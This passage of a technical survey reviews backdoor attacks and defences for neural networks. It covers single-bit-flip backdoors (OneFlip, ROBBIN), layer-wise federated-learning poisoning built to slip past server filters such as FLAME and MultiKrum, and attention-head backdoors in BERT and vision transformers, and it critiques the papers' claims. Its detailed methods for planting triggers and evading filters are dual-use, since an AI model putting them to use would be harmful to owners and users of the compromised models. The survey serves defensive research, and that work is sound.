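where wₖ is the rival's weight on the feature and mₖ is the rival's lead over t from everything else. Take a rival with a weight of 0.8 and a lead of 5. Before the change, the trigger contributes (0.75 − 0.8) × 10 = −0.5 to the contest and so slightly favours the rival. Afterwards it contributes (1.5 − 0.8) × 10 = 7, and t wins by 2. One larger weight is therefore enough if it stands out from the other classes' weights on the same feature and the trigger can drive that feature high enough. The spare feature in the earlier worked example had the same effect, but here the attacker uses a feature that the model already has.

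In principle, the attacker could instead use a very large weight and a moderate feature value. Li, Meng and colleagues tested this by setting each final-layer weight of a CIFAR-10 network to values between 1 and 40, with the attached feature raised to 2. Many weights between 1 and 30 gave a high success rate with little loss of accuracy. But final-layer weights usually lie between −1 and 1, and flipping one bit of such a weight in the 32-bit format used by full-precision models normally leaves it below 2 or makes it so large that the model stops working. OneFlip therefore uses a weight a little above 1 and relies mainly on the trigger to produce a large feature value.

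The trigger consists of a colour pattern Δ and a mask m that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A clean image x becomes x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ, and the attacker solves

minimise Σ L(f(x′), j) + λ‖m‖₁ over m and Δ

The sum runs over the attacker's clean images. The loss L is small when feature j is much larger than the extractor's other features, and the second term keeps the mask faint. A larger λ makes the trigger harder to see but reduces the feature value the trigger produces.

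Suitable weights are common. In a Vision Transformer for ImageNet, flipping one bit could raise any of 57,574 of the 768,000 final-layer weights above 1, including at least 30 for every class. The attacker then discards any weight whose change lowers accuracy by more than 0.1% on a sample of clean images.

### Results from a single flip

Li, Meng and colleagues tested OneFlip on four image datasets, giving the attacker 1,024 clean images each time. The datasets included GTSRB, which contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

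| Images and network | Clean accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

These rates apply to pairs of weights and triggers that the attacker selected in advance because they worked on all of the attacker's own images. An arbitrary final-layer weight would do worse. But a real attacker could make the same selection, so the rates are a fair measure of what one well-chosen weight can do.

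OneFlip also performs much better than the Targeted Bit Trojan, although it changes far less. When the researchers adapted the older attack to full-precision models, it needed more than 2,000 flips and reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 4.8 points. Choosing a weight that has little effect on clean images seems to matter more than choosing one that is important to the target class.

The trigger and the flip each had little effect alone on how often the model predicted the target label. On CIFAR-10, the model predicted it 14.26% of the time with only the trigger and 10.24% with only the flip, close to the 10% expected by chance. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.65% and 0.11%. These figures don't count images that the trigger pushes into some other wrong class, so the trigger may still harm an unmodified model.

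An input-time attack with the same goal is a fairer baseline for judging what the flip adds. The researchers optimised universal perturbations, each meant to make the unmodified model assign any image to one chosen class. These succeeded 44.15% of the time on CIFAR-10, 28.54% on GTSRB, 34.38% on CIFAR-100 and 56.28% on ImageNet. With one weight changed, the success rate was 43 to 71 percentage points higher. The paper does not report whether the perturbations and OneFlip's triggers were equally visible, so a difference in visibility could account for part of the gap.

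Retraining the model made the attack much less reliable. After five more rounds of training at a low learning rate, the average success rate on ImageNet was 2.15%, even though the attacker could try other bits of the same weights. The best combination still reached 98.89%, and the best rates on the other three datasets were above 99%. An attacker who no longer knows the weights would have to find that combination among many that fail, so the maximum overstates the success they could expect, although Li, Meng and colleagues see it as a continuing threat.

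Attacks on quantised models, which store weights as small whole numbers multiplied by a shared scale, need a different approach. In the 8-bit format that Rakin and colleagues used, the layer's largest weight sets the scale, so no flip can raise another weight above it. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025) presents SOLEFLIP, OneFlip's counterpart for quantised models. On CIFAR-10, a house-number dataset and ImageNet, a single flip gave an average attack success rate of 98.9%, with an average accuracy loss of 0.0%.

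### When the memory chip flips other bits too

An attacker who has found the ideal bit still has to flip it. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ROBBIN* that earlier attacks assumed more control than real memory allows. Only a small share of memory cells are vulnerable, and their positions differ even among chips of the same model. Disturbing the memory enough to flip the chosen bit also tends to flip others nearby, some of which may belong to important weights.

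Li, Meng and colleagues reproduced bit flips on two real machines, but the accuracies they reported are for models with a single changed bit. Roy and colleagues repeated OneFlip on three memory modules and also counted the unintended flips. Before the attack, their two CIFAR-10 image classifiers, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, were 90.21% and 93.34% accurate, respectively.

| Network and memory module | OneFlip's attack success rate | Clean accuracy after the attack |
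|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, module B | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-20, module C | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| VGG-16, module A | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| VGG-16, module B | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| VGG-16, module C | 70.1% | 66.7% |

OneFlip performed well on ResNet-20 with module A, which had the fewest vulnerable cells. In the other tests, it reduced clean accuracy by 12 to 41 points, enough for an owner to notice. To compare attacks fairly, Roy and colleagues gave every method a trigger of the same size in the same corner, while OneFlip normally optimises a mask over the whole image. This restriction may explain some of the drop in OneFlip's success rate, but not the loss of clean accuracy, since clean images carry no trigger.

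Roy and colleagues' own attack, ROBBIN, accounts for all the flips that a particular chip produces. The attacker first measures which bits change reliably, then arranges the model in memory so that the combined changes favour the backdoor and keep clean accuracy above a set limit. Its success rates were about 90% on all three modules, with clean accuracy of about 85% for ResNet-20 and above 85% for VGG-16. ROBBIN is therefore more dependable than OneFlip on real memory, but it lowers accuracy by several points, much more than OneFlip's ideal flip did.

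ROBBIN changes weights across the model, so its results do not measure control of the final layer. The trigger also accounts for much of the reported success. On ResNet-20, the trigger alone produced the target label 49% of the time in the full-precision model and 62% in the quantised one. Adding the weight changes on module B raised these rates to 90% and 95%, gains of 41 and 33 points.

The objection is strong against OneFlip as a memory attack. Li, Meng and colleagues themselves judged the practical risk to be low, because the attacker needs both the model's weights and a program on the same machine. The objection is much weaker against the claim that one final-layer weight can carry a backdoor, because someone who can edit the model file can change only that weight, regardless of how the memory chip behaves.

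The two routes also need different repairs. Reloading a clean file removes changes made only in memory. Roy and colleagues found that keeping the model out of vulnerable memory restored ResNet-20's accuracy to about 91%, but on the most vulnerable module this would rule out 60.9% of the memory. If the attacker has edited the saved file, reloading it brings the backdoor back, and the owner needs a trusted copy to compare it with.

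## Federated learning and the layers that carry a backdoor

A participant in federated learning can edit its own copy of the model as freely as someone with write access to a model file, but a server then averages that copy with the other participants' copies. An attacker therefore needs a change that survives averaging and gets past any filter on the server. Whether it does depends on which layers the attacker changes.

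### One round of training

Organisations and devices use federated learning to train a shared model without handing over their data, for example for medical diagnosis, fraud detection and predicting what people will type on a phone. At the start of a round, the server sends the current weights to a selection of clients. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and returns the new weights. The server combines them into

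w_new = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ stands for the weights from client i and pᵢ is that client's share of the training examples. Then the next round starts from w_new.

The server never receives the training data, so it can't check how a client produced its weights. A malicious client can therefore return a model that combines layers trained on poisoned data with layers trained on clean data.

Averaging limits how much one client can change the shared model. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, nine return 0.5 for a certain weight, and an attacker who controls the tenth wants the weight to be 1.5. If the tenth client returns 1.5, the average is only 0.6. To get 1.5 in one round, it has to return 10.5, which a filter would easily detect. The attacker can instead send modest changes over many rounds, but each one has to resemble an honest client's update.

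### Finding the layers by swapping them

*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Layer Substitution Analysis, a method malicious clients can use to find which layers they need to change. The client trains its received model on clean data until it stops improving, then trains a copy on examples with the trigger. The two models have the same structure, so the client can swap any layer between them.

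In the first test, the client puts one clean layer at a time into the backdoored model and measures how far the attack success rate (ASR) falls:

Δₗ = ASR(backdoored model) − ASR(backdoored model with clean layer l)

It then ranks the layers by this drop. In the second test, it copies backdoored layers into the clean model, starting with the layer that caused the largest drop. It stops when the clean model reaches a set fraction of the backdoored model's success rate, and the layers copied by then are the backdoor-critical layers. For example, if the fraction is 95% and the backdoored model succeeds 98% of the time, it stops when the clean model reaches 93.1%.

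The second test is necessary because a layer from another model can break a backdoor simply by fitting badly with the layers around it. A layer that also carries the backdoor into a clean model must contain part of it. The client adds layers in a fixed order and doesn't try every combination, so the set it finds is small but not always the smallest. If two layers can each serve the same function in the backdoor, replacing either one alone weakens the backdoor only slightly, so both rank low.

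Zhuang and colleagues first tried this on a small five-layer network. Replacing one layer of the backdoored model, fc1.weight, with a clean copy removed the backdoor, but replacing the other layers did not. Inserting the backdoored fc1.weight into the clean model transferred the backdoor, but inserting all the other backdoored layers together did not.

The fc1.weight layer is the first of two fully connected layers. It turns the output of the convolutional layers into 128 numbers, which the final layer uses to compute class scores. The dimensions in the paper imply that fc1.weight holds about 98% of the network's weights, so the backdoor is less localised than it looks. The experiment shows that the final layer did not carry the backdoor, but it does not show that a small part of the network can.

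### Which layers are critical

The larger networks give better evidence that a backdoor is concentrated in a few layers. Zhuang and colleagues count each array of weights and each array of constants as a separate layer, which gives ResNet-18 62 layers. With a small patch as the trigger, between 4 and 10 of these were critical. The number rose when the client trained longer or at a lower learning rate. Deeper layers were more likely to be critical, and arrays of constants never were.

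In one test, the weights of ResNet-18's final layer were critical for all three trigger patterns (a square, an apple and a watermark), although the other critical layers varied. The final layer's weights were also critical when the researchers repeated the analysis with different starting weights.

The critical layers differed for other kinds of trigger. When a second network generated a varying trigger, 17 of ResNet-18's weight layers (41%) were critical. When the trigger was an Instagram-style colour filter, only three convolutional layers were critical, and the final layer was not. A possible reason is that an ordinary feature extractor already responds to a distinctive patch, but training has made it insensitive to overall colour, so the attacker has to change the extractor.

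The final layer was not critical in the language models BERT and DistilBERT either. Their critical layers were inside the transformer blocks, mostly near the output. An attacker therefore has to run the analysis for each combination of model and trigger, rather than assume that the classification head is the right target.

### Why filters miss a change to a few layers

Many servers' filters measure how far each client's model lies from the others. The distance between two whole models combines the distances dₗ between their layers:

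D = √(Σₗ dₗ²)

If each of five poisoned layers lies 2 units from the honest average, the whole model lies √20 ≈ 4.47 units away. If the client poisons only one layer and sets the other four to the honest average, the distance is 2. For a filter that uses squared distances, the drop is from 20 to 4.

The number of altered weights matters less than how much they change. Zhuang and colleagues tested an older attack that replaces about 3% of the weights, which form a narrow path through the network. It succeeded more than 96% of the time when the server averaged all updates, but less than 5% of the time under two distance filters, because the replaced weights were very different from those of honest clients.

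In the layer-wise poisoning attack, a malicious client sends a hybrid model that takes its critical layers from a backdoored copy and all its other layers from an average of clean models trained by the attacker's clients. The attacker can also test the hybrid against a simulated filter and poison fewer layers if the filter would reject it. In the small network, one layer holds nearly all the weights, so leaving the others clean does little to reduce the hybrid's distance from clean models. The attacker did best there by blending the poisoned layer with the honest average, which also weakened the backdoor.

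### Results against server filters

The main experiments had 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. In each of 200 rounds, 10 clients trained, and exactly one of them was malicious. Half of each malicious client's data carried the trigger, a 5 × 5 square in the corner of the image. The small network classified images of clothing, and VGG19 and ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 photographs.

The server used one of several defences:

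- FLAME groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, limits the size of the rest and adds noise.
- MultiKrum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours.
- FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from a small clean data set of its own.
- RLR looks at whether clients moved each weight up or down, and reverses the change where too few of them agree.

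The table compares layer-wise poisoning with an ordinary BadNets attack, in which the malicious client trains every layer on poisoned data. It gives average attack success rates when clients hold different mixtures of classes.

| Defence | VGG19: ordinary / layer-wise | ResNet-18: ordinary / layer-wise | Small network: ordinary / layer-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.69% / 83.55% | 70.53% / 89.12% | 99.9% / 78.84% |
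| FLAME | 7.78% / 60.72% | 7.22% / 90.15% | 0.1% / 74.91% |
| MultiKrum | 7.84% / 75.93% | 3.95% / 90.12% | 0.39% / 74.94% |
| FLTrust | 67.3% / 65.44% | 75.84% / 71.52% | 68.97% / 77.05% |
| RLR | 74.01% / 89.24% | 60.83% / 82.14% | 15.09% / 0% |

FLAME and MultiKrum nearly eliminated the ordinary attack but did not stop the layer-wise attack. On ResNet-18, MultiKrum accepted 93% of the layer-wise updates but only 34% of the honest ones. The malicious updates consisted mostly of averages, so they lay closer to the centre than any single honest client's update did.

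Zhuang and colleagues checked that the choice of layers mattered by running a control in which the attacker poisoned the same number of non-critical layers. In this test, all clients had the same mixture of classes and the server used FLAME.

| Network | Ordinary attack | Critical layers | Same number of other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.58% | 83.86% | 3.36% |
| ResNet-18 | 3.33% | 89.9% | 46.48% |

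FLAME accepted 98.5% of the updates with other layers poisoned, so rejection doesn't explain why those attacks did worse. The result is clear for VGG19 but less so for ResNet-18, where poisoning layers labelled non-critical still produced the attacker's label almost half the time. In a separate test, the attack kept a high success rate after the researchers removed 60% of the critical layers from its target list. The critical set is therefore a good but inexact guide to where a backdoor can go.

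An attacker can also get past a distance filter without choosing specific layers. Zhuang and colleagues tested an attack that trained all the layers on poisoned data, with a penalty for moving away from the global model. It succeeded 94.1% of the time against FLAME, slightly more often than layer-wise poisoning. But against MultiKrum it succeeded only 3.15% of the time, compared with 95.1% for layer-wise poisoning.

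### Where layer-wise poisoning fell short

Against FLTrust, the layer-wise attack did no better than the ordinary attack on the two larger networks. Both usually succeeded, but the layer-wise attack's results varied by about 30 points around their average. ResNet-18's clean accuracy was also lower under the layer-wise attack (69.9%) than under the ordinary one (75.72%).

RLR completely stopped the original layer-wise attack on the small network but did not protect the larger networks from it. A variant designed to get past RLR reached a 66.12% success rate on the small network but stayed below 1% on the larger ones. An attacker would therefore have to know which version to use.

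According to the paper's abstract and introduction, the attack succeeds under seven defences and does not lower clean accuracy. The FLAME results contradict the claim about accuracy. VGG19's clean accuracy was 56.92% under the layer-wise attack and 62.91% under the ordinary attack, which FLAME mostly blocked. For ResNet-18, the figures were 71.48% and 76.04%.

The analysis also takes a lot of computation, since the client trains two models and then tests many hybrids. Zhuang and colleagues say that the critical layers are similar from round to round, but on ResNet-18 with no filter, reusing the first round's layers in every round gave a success rate of only 37.9%, compared with about 95% when the analysis was repeated each round. Either small differences between the sets of layers matter, or the layers that are critical in an untrained network poorly predict which layers are critical later.

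The attack became ineffective under MultiKrum when clients' data differed greatly. In that setting, the model's accuracy on clean data was below 40%, so it had barely learned its ordinary task.

### The Layer Smoothing Attack

A poisoned layer is trained to work with the other layers of a backdoored model. In a hybrid, it receives the output of clean layers instead, which can weaken both the backdoor and performance on the ordinary task. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this problem with the Layer Smoothing Attack, which finds critical layers by the same swapping method and inserts them into the clean model. The client then freezes every other layer and trains the inserted ones a little longer on poisoned data, so that they adapt to the clean layers.

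The paper is unclear about which data the client uses for this. The sentence mentions poisoned training data, but the symbol beside it denotes the poisoned validation set, which the client also uses to choose its critical layers. If the symbol is correct, the client would overestimate how well its hybrid works. This would not affect the published success rates as long as they come from separate test images.

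The comparison with layer-wise poisoning is a larger problem. Foroughi and colleagues often report different figures for that attack than Zhuang and colleagues did, even though they used the same three networks and the same numbers of clients. The table shows how many malicious updates FLAME accepted and how often the attack succeeded.

| Network | Layer-wise poisoning, Zhuang and colleagues | Layer-wise poisoning, Foroughi and colleagues | Layer Smoothing Attack |
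|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93% accepted, 90.15% success | 57% accepted, 82.14% success | 89.5% accepted, 96.98% success |
| VGG19 | 93% accepted, 60.72% success | 65.5% accepted, 92.52% success | 97% accepted, 93% success |
| Small network | 100% accepted, 74.91% success | 46.5% accepted, 65.57% success | 97% accepted, 66.28% success |

Foroughi and colleagues found that smoothing made malicious updates much harder for FLAME to detect, but the earlier paper found that FLAME already accepted nearly all of them without smoothing. Even if the newer acceptance rates are right, the increase had little effect on the attack's success rate on two of the networks. On the small one, acceptance doubled but the success rate rose by less than one percentage point.

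The success rates may not be comparable either. Foroughi and colleagues label their table "best-run", but its figures for the ordinary attack match the averages in the earlier paper. For ResNet-18 under MultiKrum, for example, the table gives 3.95%, while the earlier paper's best figure was 12.72%. If the new attack's 96.98% under FLAME is also a best result, it should be compared with the 95.41% that Zhuang and colleagues report as their best, which reduces the gain from about 15 points to less than two.

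The attack's effect on clean accuracy is similarly uncertain. One table gives ResNet-18 an accuracy of 75.24% under the new attack with FLTrust, slightly above the 74.61% without any attack. Another table gives 69.98% for what appears to be the same experiment. Foroughi and colleagues also found that clients could repeat the search for critical layers less often with little loss, which would reduce the computation the attack needs. They tested this under FLAME, whereas the earlier 37.9% came from a server without a filter, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

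### Looking for the layers from the server

If a backdoor is in a few layers, the server could examine those layers separately. Zhuang and colleagues tested the simplest version of this defense, which runs MultiKrum on each layer and keeps the clients whose updates for that layer are closest to one another. The layer-wise attack still succeeded 87.32% of the time on ResNet-18 and 94.8% on VGG19 when clients had similar data, and 52.39% and 64.33% when they did not. The poisoned classification head differed clearly from honest ones, which made it the easiest critical layer to protect. Protecting it was not enough because the poisoned convolutional layers were close to honest ones and carried the backdoor into the global model.

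Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, proposed a defence that concentrates on suspicious layers. The server has no trigger, so it can't measure attack success as the attacker does. Instead, it looks for layers on which clients disagree. For each layer, it computes

d = average of (1 − cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)) over all pairs of clients i and j

where Δᵢ is the change that client i made to the layer. Two clients that moved the layer in the same direction contribute 0, and two that moved it in opposite directions contribute 2. The server picks the five layers with the highest scores, groups clients by their changes to those layers and provisionally trusts the largest group.

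Honest clients with different data also disagree, so this first step wrongly flags many of them. A second step therefore scores each client by how its weights relate to the average update over many rounds, then removes outliers from the trusted group and readmits some suspects. According to the paper, high scores in this step indicate honesty, but its rule removes clients with unusually high scores and readmits those with low ones. Either the description or the sign of the score must be wrong.

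In the last step, the server repairs the models of clients still under suspicion. It replaces their suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client, keeps the other layers, and gives the repaired model less weight in the average. This is the attacker's layer substitution in reverse. The aim is to keep whatever an honest client in the suspect group had learned.

Abacha and colleagues' main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and covered three kinds of attack: an ordinary backdoor, one that splits the trigger among several clients, and Neurotoxin, which puts the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change. On CIFAR-10, FedSurrogate reduced the attacks' average success rate from 81.91% to 1.77%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.05% to 87.65%. FedSurrogate wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of honest clients, compared with about 32% for FLAME.

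The researchers tested layer-wise poisoning separately. They added two attacks of their own in which the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. One of these also poisons selected layers.

| Images and attack | Attack success rate | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, layer-wise poisoning | 1.08% | 95.5% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-10, own layer-selecting attack | 2.54% | 99.8% | 3.1% |
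| CIFAR-100, layer-wise poisoning | 0.18% | 99.8% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100, own layer-selecting attack | 0.22% | 100% | 1.2% |

The defence worked, but on CIFAR-10 layer-wise poisoning was the hardest attack to distinguish from honest behaviour. The rate of wrongly flagged clients exceeded the 10% limit claimed in the abstract for all attacks, and clean accuracy fell to 84.69%. The table doesn't give these attacks' success rates without the defence, so it doesn't show how strong they were in this setting.

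All 20 clients took part in every round, which gave the server a full history of each. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, a client took part in about one round in ten, so evidence against a malicious client would build up more slowly. FedSurrogate also needs honest clients to outnumber malicious ones by some margin. The ordinary backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, then rose to 15.32% at 40% and 74.94% at 45%.

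*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) presents another defence, FeRA, which examines the features each client's model produces. The server runs 64 images through every model and records the features just before the classification head. Backdoor training has to send all images with the trigger to the same small region of feature space. In the paper's experiments, this made malicious clients' features vary less than honest clients'. One filter flags clients that combine low variation with two warning signs in their weights, and another flags clients whose features vary far too much.

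Obioma and colleagues report an average attack success rate of about 1.67% when clients' data differ. But both filters rely on features computed before the classification head. In principle, an attacker who trained the feature extractor honestly and poisoned only the head would leave those features normal, no matter how much the head changed.

### Keeping the classification head on the client

The server can stop collecting classification heads instead of searching for malicious ones. In *FL-PLAS*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed that clients send only their feature extractors. The server averages these and returns the result, which each client attaches to a classification head that stays on its device. A malicious client can still corrupt its own classification head, but the server and the other clients never receive it.

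The idea came from an experiment on a small digit classifier. Zhang and colleagues trained a clean model and a backdoored one, split each into an extractor and a classification head, and tested all four combinations.

| | Clean extractor | Backdoored extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean classification head | 10% attack success | 10% attack success |
| Backdoored classification head | 100% attack success | 100% attack success |

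The extractor made no difference, and 10% is chance level for ten classes. A clean extractor evidently responded to the trigger, a small white box, strongly enough for a backdoored classification head to use the response. The researchers report the same pattern for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The digit classifier's head consisted of two of its four layers, so this result is consistent with the finding from Zhuang and colleagues' small network, where the one critical layer came just before the final layer.

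FL-PLAS needs neither an honest majority nor clean data on the server. In the main test, 90 of 100 clients were malicious. The table gives attack success rates. For FL-PLAS, the researchers measured these rates on honest clients' models.

| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FL-PLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, handwritten digits | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | 35% | 11% | 5% |
| Trigger, CIFAR-100 | 49% | 1% | 1% |
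| Green cars labelled "bird" | 46% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Unusual aircraft labelled "truck" | 84% | 85% | 47% |

FL-PLAS defended against triggers about as well as FLTrust, which needs its own clean data. The rare aircraft pictures were much harder to defend against, and almost half still received the attacker's label. Honest clients had trained their own heads, so keeping the head local can't have been enough to stop this attack.

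The defence also lowers accuracy somewhat when the classification head is a large part of the network, because clients then share less of what they learn. On handwritten digits, FL-PLAS reached 94% accuracy, compared with 97% without an attack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by only one point.

The best place to cut the network is less obvious than the swapping experiment suggests. In a test with MobileNet on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 10.9% of the time when clients shared 11 layers and 36.9% when they shared 12. Some of the backdoor was therefore in a layer below the final one. The row for 13 layers, labelled "classifier", gives a success rate of zero, which contradicts the trend the researchers describe.

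Zhang and colleagues mention layer-wise poisoning but do not test it. The experiment with a separate MultiKrum filter for each layer gives reason to doubt that FL-PLAS would stop it. In that experiment, poisoned convolutional layers got a backdoor into the model even though the final layer was easy to filter. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoors for transfer learning are a more direct threat, because an honest client would complete the attack by training its own classification head. Keeping the final layer local should also help little with models such as BERT, where that layer was not critical.

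### How many clients are malicious in practice

The success rates in these experiments depend on how many clients the attacker controls. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), which evaluates poisoning attacks on federated learning in production, argues that deployed systems have far fewer malicious clients than researchers usually assume. It studies untargeted poisoning, which tries to lower overall accuracy and so works directly against the honest clients' training. A backdoor meets less resistance because honest data rarely contains the trigger, so it may need fewer malicious clients.

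Zhuang and colleagues tested smaller shares of malicious clients on ResNet-18 with FLAME and MultiKrum. Layer-wise poisoning still worked when 2% of clients were malicious, which meant one poisoned update every five rounds, but failed at 1%, or one every ten rounds. They suggest that averaging with honest updates cancelled the backdoor between attacks.

These tests spaced the attacks evenly, which probably helped the backdoor last. Random client selection would produce longer gaps between attacks, in which the backdoor could fade. Even if ten of 100 clients were malicious, a server that picked ten clients at random each round would pick no malicious ones in about a third of rounds.

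The 2% result only partly answers the objection. In a network of a million phones, 2% is 20,000 devices, and few attackers could control that many. In a group of ten hospitals, one compromised member is 10%, the share used in the main experiments. Layer-wise poisoning is therefore a more realistic threat to small federations than to large ones. In a small federation, the server can also keep a record of every participant and apply the kind of long-term check that FedSurrogate uses.

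## Attacks on attention heads and inner transformer layers

The layers that carried Zhuang and colleagues' backdoor in BERT were inside the transformer blocks. A single attention head in those blocks is a smaller target than a whole layer. Researchers have made two claims about attention heads, which need different evidence. One is that an attacker who controls training or the weights can put a backdoor into chosen heads. The other is that ordinary poisoning, where training determines which parts of the model change, tends to concentrate the backdoor in a few heads anyway.

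### What an attention head computes

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, its state, for every position in the input, such as a word or an image patch. From each state, an attention head computes three shorter lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j and converts the results into attention weights that add up to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

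where d is the length of a key. The output at position i is the average of all the values, weighted by Aᵢⱼ. If a trigger word scores 4 points higher than each of three other words, it receives 95% of the weight, and the output is almost entirely the trigger's value. The layer adds together the contributions of all its attention heads, then adds the total to the state. Altering one attention head therefore changes one term in a sum and leaves the other attention heads in that layer as they were, although later layers receive the altered state. Many attention heads also contribute little. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning and Malicious Injection*, cite earlier work in which removing some of them even improved a model.

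### A loss that directs attention to the trigger

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, first examined ordinary poisoning by planting a rare-word backdoor in BERT and measuring how much attention the trigger received. In the 1% of attention heads with the strongest concentration, the trigger's average weight was 0.890, compared with 0.210 in a clean model. Across all heads, the average was 0.125 in the backdoored model and 0.042 in the clean one. On clean text, the two models behaved almost identically. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports a similar effect in several models, where triggers gave certain attention heads highly consistent patterns.

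These measurements support the second claim, but only partly. An attention head can attend to the trigger without causing the wrong label.

Lyu and colleagues then made the pattern a training goal. Their method picks attention heads at random in each layer and adds one term to the usual losses on clean and poisoned text:

L = −average of Aᵢₜ over poisoned texts, positions i and chosen attention heads

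where t is the trigger's position. The term is 0 when the chosen attention heads ignore the trigger and −1 when every position gives it full attention, so minimising the loss pushes attention towards the trigger. It does not apply to clean text. An attacker who can only supply data can't use this method, because it changes the loss function.

The table shows attack success rates for BERT on SST-2 film reviews, with 1% of the training data poisoned and every poisoned text correctly labelled.

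| Trigger or method | Ordinary version | With the attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNets) | 21.8% | 100% |
| Fixed sentence | 57.6% | 100% |
| Layerwise Weight Poisoning | 60.1% | 94.5% |
| Writing style | 38.4% | 49.1% |
| Sentence structure | 36.1% | 43.9% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than two points in these cases. The gain depends on the poisoned texts being correctly labelled, since the rare word already succeeded 99.9% of the time when the attacker could also mislabel them. A correctly labelled review contains plenty of ordinary words that explain its label, so the model has little reason to learn the trigger until the extra loss gives it one. Style and structure probably gained less because they offer no particular word to attend to. When Lyu and colleagues added the method to another attack on RoBERTa, success rose from 15.6% to 41.4%, but clean accuracy fell from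 93.8% to 80.4%.

The number of attention heads chosen made little difference to the attack, which worked well once those heads gave the trigger more than about 60% of their attention. The heads were chosen at random, so many heads seem able to support the attack. But the rest of the network was trained at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show that the chosen heads contained the whole backdoor.

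### Inserting a malicious attention head

Zhao, Sun and colleagues separated the malicious part from the rest of the model. Their attacker removes the attention head at the same position in every layer, such as the third head in each of 12 layers, along with the parts of the network that process its output. The attacker tries each position and chooses the one whose removal reduces accuracy least.

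The attacker also trains a narrow transformer with the same number of layers but only one attention head in each. Its training minimises

average of [g(x)² + (g(x̃) − a)²]

where g is the narrow network's output, x is a clean input and x̃ is an input with the trigger. The output should therefore be close to 0 on clean inputs and close to a chosen number a when the trigger is present. The attacker inserts this network into the vacated positions, cuts its connections to its neighbours and adds its output to the target class's logit. If the training worked perfectly, the trigger raises that logit by a and leaves the others unchanged, like the spare feature in the earlier worked example.

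The researchers call the attack retraining-free because the target model undergoes no further training, though the inserted network is trained for up to 100 passes through its data. The attacker can reuse the inserted network. One trained on traffic signs still gave a 100% success rate when inserted into a CIFAR-10 classifier.

The results below are for a noise patch on images and a rare word in text.

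| Data and model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy afterwards | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 100% | 93.45% | −5.03 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-L | 100% | 97.89% | −0.29 |
| Traffic signs, ViT-B | 100% | 98.74% | +3.14 |
| SST-2, BERT with 12 layers | 99.67% | 91.38% | −1.53 |
| SST-2, BERT with 8 layers | 100% | 80.51% | −10.7 |

The abstract describes the loss of clean accuracy as negligible, but that is true of only some of these models. Most of the loss came from removing the original attention heads. On CIFAR-10, this lowered ViT-B's accuracy by between 4.97 and 24.37 points, depending on the heads chosen. Larger models lost less accuracy, and on traffic signs removing the heads improved it.

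Two other claims in the paper are doubtful. Zhao, Sun and colleagues say the attack leaves the architecture unchanged. But a transformer normally rescales each state using the average and spread of all its numbers, while the attacked model rescales the inserted part separately. Editing weights alone can't do that, so the attacker would also have to change the model's code. They also argue that fine-tuning can't alter the inserted network because it is isolated from the rest of the model. But the network's output contributes to the target class's logit, so training on errors in that logit can change the network's weights. They tested the attack against pruning and three detection methods, but not ordinary fine-tuning.

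Despite its name, the "malicious head" attack modifies more than one attention head. In ViT-B, it replaces 12 of the 144 attention heads, changes parts of the layers around them and edits the classification head. The experiments show that a narrow path through the whole network can carry a backdoor, but they do not show that a single attention head in one layer can.

### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

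Since every attention head adds its output to a shared state, researchers can also look for a backdoor in that state without first deciding which component produced it. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026), the researchers took pairs of images that were identical except for the trigger. At each layer, they calculated the average difference in the model's state:

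r = average of (state with trigger − state without trigger)

They call this average the backdoor direction. To remove it from the model, they scaled r to length 1 and changed every weight matrix W that adds to the state:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would add (5, 0) to the state. The part along r has length 3, so the edited layer adds (3.2, −2.4) instead, which has no component along r.

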